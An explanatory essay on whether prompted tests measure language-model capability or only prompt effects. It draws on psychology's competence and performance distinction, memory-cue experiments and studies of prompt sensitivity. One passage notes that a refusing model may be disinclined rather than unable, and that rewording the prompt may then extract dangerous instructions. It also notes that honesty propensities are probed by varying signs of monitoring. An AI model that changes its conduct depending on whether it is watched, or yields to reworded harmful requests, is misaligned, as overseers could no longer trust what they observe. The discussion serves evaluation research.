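# Whether Prompted Tests Measure What Language Models Can Do or Only What the Prompt Brings Out

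## What is a prompted test, and why might it mismeasure a model?

A prompted test gives a language model a written input, called the prompt, and scores the model's reply. Most claims about what language models can do rest on such tests. Well-known examples include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software that the model has to fix). The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and readers tend to treat that number as a measurement of the model.

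But the score also depends on the prompt. The same model may score higher or lower if a tester rewords the question, adds a solved example or asks for a different form of answer. A tester who has to decide whether a model could help someone write a computer virus wants to know what the model can do, but has only its replies as evidence, and those may show only what the prompt brings out.

### From a prompt to an answer

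Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the city of Leiden, in which one common method leaves "beautiful" and "summer" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

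The model itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, often billions, which its developers set by training. The function takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The model might give 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney" (these figures are invented) and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. A separate step then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The chosen token joins the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

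P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, token 1, token 2) × …

Someone who samples ten answers to the Australia prompt should expect about two to be "Sydney", so a single reply, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the model. Every token of the prompt also enters the calculation, so two wordings that mean the same to a person are different inputs to the function. Van Duijn and colleagues note that changing the words, or just their order, can change the answer.

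The model's training also matters. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the line "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because quiz questions often come in lists. That continuation is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question or show whether the model would have produced "Canberra" after a line that looked like the start of an answer. In later stages, together called post-training, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then often on human preferences between replies or on automatic checks of correctness. An instruction-trained model will normally respond to the same line with an answer.

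### One model, two scores

Suppose a tester has 100 questions that each describe a chemical element and ask for its name. A model gets 40% right when the prompt contains only the question, and the same model, unchanged, gets 70% right when the prompt also includes three solved questions before the new one.

The first prompt may have hidden a capability. Perhaps the model could already name 70 of the elements, but the bare question led it to write about an element's industrial uses without naming the element.

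Or the second prompt may have made the answers easier to guess. If the answers to the three solved questions are all metals, and so are most of the other answers, the examples narrow the likely answers to metals. Some of the 30 extra points would then come from lucky guesses.

The scoring rule may also be at fault. If the scoring program accepts only "tungsten", it will reject correct answers such as "W" and "It is tungsten, also known as wolfram". In that case the solved examples only showed the model which format to use, and the 40% was wrong even as a count of correct answers.

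Chance can also produce a gap between two scores, especially when the test has few questions. Suppose the two prompts are equally good and give the model a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. With ten questions, the two scores would still differ by three or more correct answers about one time in four. With 100 questions, a gap of 30 would be extremely unlikely. The tester in the example can therefore largely rule out chance, which would not be possible with a ten-question test.

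Several of these explanations can be true together, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which ones are. A tester who saw only the 40% might conclude from the model's failures that it cannot name the other 60 elements, while one who saw only the 70% might conclude from its successes that it knows 70. Either conclusion could be wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues connect the first kind of error with dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a recognizably human way, and the second with reading human-like abilities into a model's output too easily.

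### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model, and the current debate uses two of their distinctions. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers.

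A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker may lose track of a sentence with four nested clauses because working memory is limited. By contrast, an English speaker who understands nothing of a Mandarin sentence doesn't know the language.

These failures can look alike from the outside. Developmental and comparative psychologists have dealt with this by guessing what the obstacle might be, removing it and testing again. For example, babies drop their toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. This might be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers used puppet shows instead, which required the babies only to look, the babies stared measurably longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

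Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak English, but this may simply be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone considers this a real failure, because the difference remained after the obstacle was removed, which made it safer to say that the competence was missing. The distinction between competence and performance gives a reason to test a failing system again, but it does not excuse every failure, since the new test may also suggest that the competence is missing.

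Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. One might object that it makes no sense to call a computer program competent because it does not "know" anything, but these definitions do not use that word. Whether a model counts as competent does depend on which conditions count as ideal, so any definition of a capability that a model does not show has to specify them.

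Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or know the material and do badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply this caution almost exclusively to successes. Researchers suspect that a model with a good score has cheated somehow, but few ask whether something like panic caused a bad score. Millière and Rathkopf suspect a respectable motive, the wish to restrain exaggerated claims about machines, but argue that one bias is a poor way to correct another.

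### Available and accessible

The other borrowed distinction comes from research on human memory. When someone fails to recall a word, the word may be lost, or it may still be stored but not retrievable at that moment. Psychologists call a stored item available, and call it accessible if the person can produce it with the cues given. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) reported the classic experiment in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*.

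The experiment tested high-school students in and around Toronto and used the records of 929 of them. Each student heard one taped list of words, once. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged in categories of one, two or four words, and the tape gave each category's name just before its words (for instance, "weapons" and then "bomb, cannon"). The students knew they had to remember only the words. For the recall test, half of the students in each class got a booklet with numbered blank lines, and the other half got a booklet that listed the category names.

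Students given the category names as cues recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference on the easiest list (12 words in three categories) was too small to rule out chance. The difference was largest on the list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students with cues recalled about 35 of those words and students without cues recalled about 16, so the cues group recalled 19.8 more words, or 126% more.

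The experiment shows more than that hints help, because the two groups were treated differently only once the test began. Both halves of a class had heard the same tape under the same conditions, and nobody knew beforehand which booklet they would get, so the two groups had stored the same amount. The extra words that the students with cues recalled must also have been in the memories of the students without cues, who could not retrieve them. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that nobody can infer what is available in memory from what is accessible.

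Some of the benefit of cues could come from guessing. A student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it, and students with cues did write down more wrong words from the right categories. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the size of this effect on the list of 24 words in six categories, where cues had helped only a little. Students with cues wrote 3.1 more words on average than students without them. Based on published word-association norms, a word that comes to mind for a category had about a 5% chance of matching a given word on the list, so guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words. The actual gain was 1.7 words, more than ten times as many.

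All the students then took a second test with the category names provided. Those who had no cues on the first test improved on every list except the easiest, but they still recalled fewer words than the group that had cues both times. That group averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second, so repeating the test did not help them. No group took both tests without cues, which would have been the cleaner comparison.

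The cues increased the number of categories from which a student recalled at least one word, but not the number of words per recalled category. On the lists with more than one word to a category, that number averaged 2.32 both with and without cues. It seems that a category name let students reach a whole group of words they would otherwise have missed, but did little to help them recall more words from a group they had already reached.

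Later work suggests that not just any good hint would have done as well. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that a cue works to the extent that it helps re-create the specific way the person first stored the information (Macmillan, *6.3 Retrieval*). In their experiment, people studied pairs such as whisky and WATER and had to remember the capitalized word. Later they saw words such as "lake" and wrote down whatever came to mind, which was often "water". When asked which of the words they had written came from the study list, they recognized only 24% of the studied words among them. When given the original cues, such as "whisky", they recalled 63%.

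"Lake" is usually a far better hint for "water" than "whisky" is, but someone who learned "water" alongside "whisky" may recall it from "whisky" and not from "lake". An experimenter who tried only "lake" would then be wrong to conclude that the word had been forgotten. A cue works best when it matches the context in which something was learned. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the type of network behind most current language models, with keywords in the prompt as the cues. If the parallel holds, the prompt that best brings out a fact may be the one that most resembles the training text in which the fact occurred, which need not be the phrasing an examiner would choose.

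The parallel is imperfect because someone who tests a language model seldom knows what its training text contained. Tulving and Pearlstone had played the tape, so they knew that every student had heard every word on the list. When a hint leads a model to the right answer, it is harder to tell whether the hint helped the model retrieve something it had learned or gave it the answer.

### The two answers

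Nobody in this debate denies that prompts move scores. The disagreement is about what to make of it.

On one view, prompted tests do measure what a model can do, though imperfectly, as exams do for students. If a prompt halves the score, the solution is a better test, with clear instructions, a fair scoring rule, enough questions and more than one wording. If the model still fails, the failure is its own, as it was Nim's. People who hold this view can add that an ability isn't worth much if it appears only under some odd phrasing that no user would think of.

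The other view is that a score describes a model and a prompt together. No prompt is neutral, since a bare question may leave out a cue the model needs and a fuller one may give away part of the answer. A model that fails might therefore have succeeded with another cue, as the category names worked in Toronto, and when a model succeeds, it is unclear how much the prompt contributed. Testing more wordings samples more prompts, but on this view the result still depends on both the model and the prompts.

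## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

A hypothetical model adds three-digit numbers reliably only when the digits have spaces between them. It gets 97% of sums right when they are written like "4 8 2 + 3 1 7 =", but only 8% when they are written like "482 + 317 =". Can this model add three-digit numbers?

The two lines are the same sum but different sequences of tokens. In the tokenizer of Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, according to *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), while "4 8 2" takes several. That model gets about 99% of ordinary three-digit sums right, so the imagined failure is more extreme than the real one. But the problem is real, and *TokEval* (2026) treats the way a tokenizer splits numbers as a direct influence on arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested sums of seven-digit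 numbers with separators that forced the digits into different groups, such as 3#790#206 and 379,020,6.

### A pattern across conditions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a capability as a disposition, meaning a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, although nothing is happening to it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. They write a disposition as

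p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of some behaviour v, given the conditions π and the properties θ of the system. Here v is a correct sum, and π might cover the number of digits, the number of carries and the spacing. The tester keeps the model fixed, varies the conditions and records how the probability changes. For the imagined model, the result might look like this:

| | No carries | Two carries |
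|---|---|---|
| Digits with spaces | 99% | 95% |
| Digits without spaces | 9% | 7% |

Carries usually make a sum harder, but here they have little effect, while the spaces have a very large one. That suggests the model has more trouble reading the numbers than adding them. A single score would hide this, because a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of sum would give 52.5%, which doesn't describe the model's performance on any of them. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight odd things into it, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, and counting how many react. If five react, the tea is "62.5%" hot, a number that tends to rise with the heat but isn't a temperature.

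They also want testers to choose the conditions and place them on a scale of difficulty before the test. Otherwise "difficult" means "whatever this model gets wrong", and difficulty cannot explain the errors. Testers also have to state which system they are measuring. A ten-line program that inserts spaces would turn the imagined model into a system that adds ordinary numbers well, but the capability would belong to the model and program together.

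The table still doesn't settle whether the model can add. Voudouris and colleagues count a task's difficulty as part of what a capability is about, but they count a prompt's phrasing as a confound, which shifts the score without reflecting the capability. Spacing could be either. If it is a confound, the model can add and the ordinary test was a bad one, but if it is part of the difficulty, the model can add only when someone makes the input easier. To decide, we would need a theory of what makes sums hard for language models, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that such theories barely exist yet.

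### What the model would do if it tried

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes a definition proposed by philosophers, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

The quotation marks signal that the model need not want anything. It counts as trying to add if addition explains its output better than alternatives such as copying or guessing. A tester can check this by changing the input. If 482 becomes 483, the answer should go up by one, and if "+" becomes "plus", the answer should stay the same. This check can identify some correct answers that don't come from addition. A model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, answer 799. What is 482 + 317?" may well produce the right number, but it would produce the same number for any other sum.

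With spaces, the imagined model passes both checks and nearly always succeeds. The conditional account requires only that trying lead reliably to success under some conditions, so on this account the model can add.

However, removing the spaces changes the model's answer, even though it leaves the sum the same, just as writing "plus" does. Applied strictly, the check would show that the model was not adding even when it got the sums right. A defender can reply that the tester should hold the spacing fixed and vary only the numbers and the wording. That seems reasonable, but then the tester is deciding which changes count, and the dispositional account left that decision open too.

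The definition has a clear advantage, which is that it separates attempts from successes. If a model never hits on the right answer without attempting the sum, then

P(correct) = P(attempt) × P(correct | attempt)

A model that scores 8% on a set of sums could be weak at arithmetic, attempting every sum and getting 8% of them right. It could also attempt only 8% of the sums, get all of those right, and treat the rest as telephone numbers, which would not be a weakness in arithmetic.

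How often a model attempts something reflects its propensity, or what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that a capability varies with the demands of the task, while a propensity varies with the incentives in the situation. For example, using longer numbers makes a sum harder. Telling the model that the user is a pupil who should work out the answer alone doesn't make the sum harder, but it may change whether the model gives the answer. To measure a propensity for honesty, they suggest varying how the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether there are signs of monitoring.

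The difference between being unable and being disinclined matters most for dangerous tasks. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may be either, and the refusal looks the same. If it is disinclined, another prompt may get the explanation. When testers cannot ethically run the dangerous task, Voudouris and colleagues propose testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They concede that finding the shared structure is the hard part. The conditional account is also difficult to apply here, because if no prompt ever gets a model to try, nobody can observe what happens when it does.

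### Capacity under ideal conditions

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, so for them the question is whether those conditions include the spaces. Ideal conditions cannot include just anything, such as a calculator, because Millière and Rathkopf judge what counts as ideal by causes inside the system. An obstacle is external to a competence if the failure comes from parts of the system that do not contribute when it succeeds.

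They describe three kinds of obstacle in language models. A test may demand some extra skill, the model may have too little computation available before it answers, or one mechanism may interfere with another. In their example of interference, researchers trained small networks to add numbers on a kind of clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed number. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorized earlier kept disrupting it until later in training.

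Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers correctly when their digits are separated by spaces, but fails when a number such as "482" is a single token. It may have a general procedure for adding digit by digit but never break the token into digits. In that case it is competent at addition, and its failure comes from an earlier step. Or it may have only memorized sums in the spaced format, which would require a large table, since there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf deny that such a table amounts to competence, because it doesn't help with new cases. Both kinds of model could get the same scores on three-digit sums. Four-digit sums might distinguish them, although a model with a genuine procedure could also fail on longer numbers.

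Their warning about human-centred tests applies here in two ways. First, people see so easily that 482 consists of a four, an eight and a two that a human tester may not notice the test requires it. Second, if the model adds by a method that no school teaches, that is no reason to deny that it adds. We should judge the method by how general it is. They argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a competent system doesn't have to share them.

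### Is there anything behind the behaviour?

The linguist Roni Katzir denies that a language model's failures can hide a competence. When people lose track of nested clauses, as in "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran", more time often helps, which suggests that they knew the grammar already. In 2023 Katzir argued that nothing comparable happens in language models and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes and disputes this passage. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, still classes the models' errors as errors of competence. The reason, given in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), is that nothing suggests that more time or working memory would change what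 the models do with such sentences.

Katzir argues against the claim that language models are good theories of human language, but the argument also applies to arithmetic. The imagined model computes a fixed function of its input, which gives right answers for one notation and wrong answers for another. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the model can "really" add.

The part about time is an empirical claim, and it is false for some models. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal computation for more or fewer rounds before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same prompt and the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

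Other replies look for competence outside the model's answers. *Prompting is not a substitute* locates it in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text. In tests of grammar, these can differ from the model's answers to questions about the same sentences. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) measured the internal representations of several models and found more linguistic competence there than in their prompted answers. Training the models to follow instructions narrowed the gap but did not significantly change the internal measure, as one would expect if the training mainly made existing knowledge easier to express. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, the information researchers decode from a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does.

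Katzir could fairly answer that extra rounds of computation and extra spaces are just further inputs to the function. Part of the disagreement is therefore about wording, since a complete map of the kind Voudouris and colleagues want would contain the same information as Katzir's function. But a tester only ever has a few thousand replies and must predict the rest. If the model can add but cannot split "482" into digits, hyphens between the digits should work as well as spaces. A tester who knows only that the model fails on one notation and succeeds on another has no basis for predicting how it will handle hyphens, which is a good practical reason to keep the distinction.

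### Ability as an estimate

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat a score as evidence about a quantity that nobody observes directly. This is how psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has long treated exam results. In their simplest model, the score φ on question i has three parts:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's true score on the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. With a single wording, nobody can separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ). Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the shifts average to zero over all natural phrasings of a question, so the mean score over many wordings approaches θᵢ.

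They tried this on seven small open models and eight tasks. For each question they drew 20 rewordings from a pool of about 150 that people had checked, and averaged the results. They estimated the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions and keeps each question's rewordings together because they are not independent. The averages differed from the scores on the original wordings by up to 15 percentage points, in both directions.

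For the imagined model, the method's result depends heavily on what counts as natural. If 1% of people write sums with spaces between the digits, the true score is 0.01 × 97% + 0.99 × 8%, or about 9%. If half of them do, it is 52.5%. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that the real distribution of phrasings is unknowable and that the tester chooses any set of rewordings. Their θ is a good estimate of how the model will do for typical users but a poor guide to latent capability, because a prompt that works very well but that few people would write barely affects the average.

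They also consider item response theory, which many standardized tests use. It makes the probability of a correct answer depend on ability and on the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A given percentage correct on hard questions then indicates more ability than the same percentage on easy ones. Voudouris and colleagues object that testers usually estimate difficulty from the failures of whichever models they included, so one model's estimated ability can change when another joins the comparison. A difficulty figure also doesn't explain what makes a question hard. Most models would get "482 + 317" right, so it would count as easy, and the statistics would not reveal the missing spaces.

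### Between "some prompt" and "every prompt"

Having a capability must mean more than producing the right output for some prompt. A prompt can contain the answer, and researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, prompts can force a model to produce chosen outputs. Even a program that picks tokens at random will sometimes write the correct answer.

Part of the trouble is whether the prompt may change from sum to sum. If it may, a tester can easily get the right answer to any sum by working it out and putting the result in the prompt. Finding one format that works for nearly every sum, including sums the tester has not seen, is much harder. Putting spaces between the digits does work that widely, which is why the imagined model's 97% is impressive.

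Requiring success on every prompt is too strict a standard for having a capability. A model that follows instructions will fail an addition test if the prompt says "Whatever I ask, answer 0", but it would be odd to conclude that it cannot add. People would also fail this standard, since a bad enough question can confuse anyone.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability by a stated family of tasks, such as all the sums in some range, and a rule for combining the results. If the rule is an average, a random sample of tasks gives a good estimate, whatever is going on inside the model. They prove that if the rule requires every answer to be right, no practical number of tests from the outside can in general establish the capability, because all the errors may lie in a small region that the tests miss. For example, if a model gets just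 81 of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers wrong, a random test of 1,000 sums would find no errors about 90% of the time.

A usable claim has to fall between these standards and specify a range of prompts, a limit on the help they give and a threshold for success. An example is "The model gets at least 95% of three-digit sums right, in any ordinary English wording, if there are spaces between the digits and the prompt contains no worked steps." This is compatible with the claim that the same model fails when the spaces are missing, and the two claims together show what is latent and what brings it out.

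The hardest limit to set is how much help the prompt may give. One useful test is whether something that lacks the capability could have supplied the help. A program can insert spaces between digits without doing any arithmetic, so the model still has to do all the addition. But someone who writes "remember to carry the one from the last column" in the prompt has already done part of the sum.

How often a model must succeed before we say it has a capability depends on how the claim will be used. An 8% success rate is useless in an accounting program. But if a model is used to break into a computer, and each attempt has an independent 8% chance of working, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 81% chance of getting in.

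## How much does a score change when only the wording changes?

Early measurements suggested that a score can change a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and changed only the layout, for example by writing "PASSAGE:" instead of "Passage:" or using a different separator after it. They tried ten randomly chosen layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Which of two models scored higher could also depend on the layout. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another.

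In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 200 versions for a typical task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%, so neither word was simply clearer.

In their main results, Sclar and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, while Mizrahi and colleagues, on most of their tasks, accepted only answers that matched the expected text exactly. Under fixed rules like these, a score may change because the model's answer changed or only because the rule failed to recognize it.

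### Right answers in the wrong form

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in the reply they requested. One asked for "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "Response:". They scored the models first by the usual rules and then with a second language model as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

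Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters as the next token, rather than by reading its reply. This works well when the model is about to write a letter. But if it is about to write "I have chosen option B", the likely next token is "I", and the tiny probabilities of the four letters may not reliably show which answer it would have given.

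On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the customary rule, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Blind guessing among four options would also get 25%. With the judge, Gemma-2 averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this must be a misprint, because 12 scores with so small a standard deviation cannot be that far apart. The ranking of models also became steadier with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

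Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same generation as the models that Sclar and colleagues tested, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%. Scoring methods therefore probably caused some of the early alarm. Fixed rules can work, though. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. In multiple-choice tests, rewording only the correct option raises scores by 5 to 9 points, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026).

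A judge is also a prompted model, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts depend on how their instructions are phrased, with no phrasing consistently best. But Hua and colleagues checked their judge against three students who marked 3,600 answers, and its verdicts mostly agreed with the students'.

But wording still mattered when the students marked the answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 86% of the questions. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52%, so for nearly half of those questions the template affected whether the answer was right.

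### Typos, padding and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions themselves. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of their changes damaged the words, by adding typos, deleting small words such as "of", splitting or merging words, or inserting runs of spaces. Others padded the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. A third kind paraphrased the question with the help of GPT-4o. (The benchmark also adds assigned roles and emotional phrases.) This table gives the points lost, averaged over the six benchmarks, under the most harmful change of each kind:

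| | Damaged words | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score. The typo program gave each word a 50% chance of an error, a much higher rate than in most people's typing. Even so, in a check of 2,400 damaged questions, a model judge flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer.

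Seven of the eight models lost at most about one point when the questions were paraphrased, and one of these, the smallest Llama model, did slightly better. One possible reason is that GPT-4o, which paraphrased the questions, made awkward ones plainer. GPT-5 lost more, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, a setting in which it does very little intermediate work before answering. It got 74% on the original questions this way, less than the 76% of Qwen-4b, a small open model that was allowed to reason at length. GPT-5's larger drop may therefore be due more to the setting than to the model itself.

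The drop of "up to ~21%" in the paper's abstract is the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1-8B lost when its prompts were put in quotation marks. Much of that drop may again be a scoring problem. The scoring program counted only a letter inside a special answer tag, so a model that chose the right option but left out the tag got no credit. When the prompts also contained solved examples, quotation marks lowered the same model's score from 33% to 11%. That is well below the score expected from random guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the program could find.

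On a programming test that involved completing short functions, the open model Qwen-32B's score fell from 37% to 1% when the prompts contained damaged words. The model had copied the damage into its code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which has the right logic but will not run. The scoring was fair, because broken code is useless to a programmer, but the failure is weak evidence that the model could not work out the functions.

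Among the six open models, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between neighbours. Quotation marks and line breaks at the ends of the prompt disturbed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, while most other changes left the correlation above 0.8. Deliberately choosing prompts to favour one model can change the ranking much more. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and write no replies. They could put any of six models first by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst.

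### Separating hard questions from unlucky wordings

A model may get 50% on a test because half of the questions are too hard for it, or because it gets every question right under half of the wordings. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item (the underlying question) and P the wording. Then

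Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much the items differ in their average success. The second is the variance within each item as the wording changes, averaged over the items. Suppose a model answers four items, each in four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
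| Item B | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 4 |
| Item C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Item D | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 of 4 |

The items' averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.5. The first term is the mean squared distance from the overall average:

(0.5² + 0.5² + 0² + 0²) / 4 = 0.125

For results that are all 0 or 1 with average m, the variance is m(1 − m). That gives 0 for items A and B and 0.25 for items C and D, so the second term is

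(0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125

The total is 0.25, half from items and half from wording. Romanou and colleagues call the wording's share the brittleness score, so the score here is 50%. They report scores of about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial models.

A brittleness score is the share of the variance that comes from wording, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that wording matters much in practice. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 items right in every wording and the last item right in half of them. The total variance is only about 0.005, but about half of it comes from wording, so the model's brittleness score is about 50% even though rewording affects only one item.

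Romanou and colleagues' score also includes some chance variation, because they collected only one reply per item and wording. If a model would answer the same prompt differently on a second try, their method counts that difference as an effect of the wording. They therefore treat the figure as an upper bound.

### How far the two studies conflict

The model in the table above scores 50% with every wording. Hua and colleagues measure how much the total score varies between prompts, and by that measure this model has no sensitivity. By the brittleness score, wording accounts for half of the variance. Both descriptions are correct, because gains on one item cancel losses on another in the total score.

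Real models can also keep nearly the same overall accuracy when questions are reworded, even though their answers to individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing the questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, changed the accuracy of four OpenAI models by less than three points. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38% of questions right in the original wording, but only 25% if it had to get every paraphrase right.

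The two studies also tested different changes. Hua and colleagues varied well-formed instructions and answer formats, while the largest losses in *Brittlebench* came from damaged words and stray punctuation. Their tests are most alike on paraphrasing, and there they nearly agree that the average score hardly changes, except for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They disagree mainly over whether prompt sensitivity is "largely an artifact" of scoring, as Hua and colleagues conclude. That seems right for large swings in total scores across ordinary templates, but their own GPQA results show that it doesn't account for the individual answers that change.

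In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a model judge, as Hua and colleagues recommend, and still found many such changes. They gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem, with random sampling turned off. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems right as originally written. It got 99% right in at least one wording, but only 38% in every wording.

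The 38% is less bad than it sounds, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 rewordings correctly would get all 20 right for only 36% of problems. Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty, since only language models checked them. The type of rewording that turned the most correct answers into wrong ones split a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the printed example, which is abridged, the questions about four books omit the books' thicknesses. Phi-4 answered that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full version omitted them too.

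### Models from 2026

Newer models are less sensitive to changes in wording, but they are still affected. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger and fine-tuned ones. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did far worse than two Claude models given the same prompts on a set of legal classification tasks. On one task, where about half of the correct answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 said "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt included solved examples and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. The answers themselves had changed, so a more lenient scorer would not have removed the difference.

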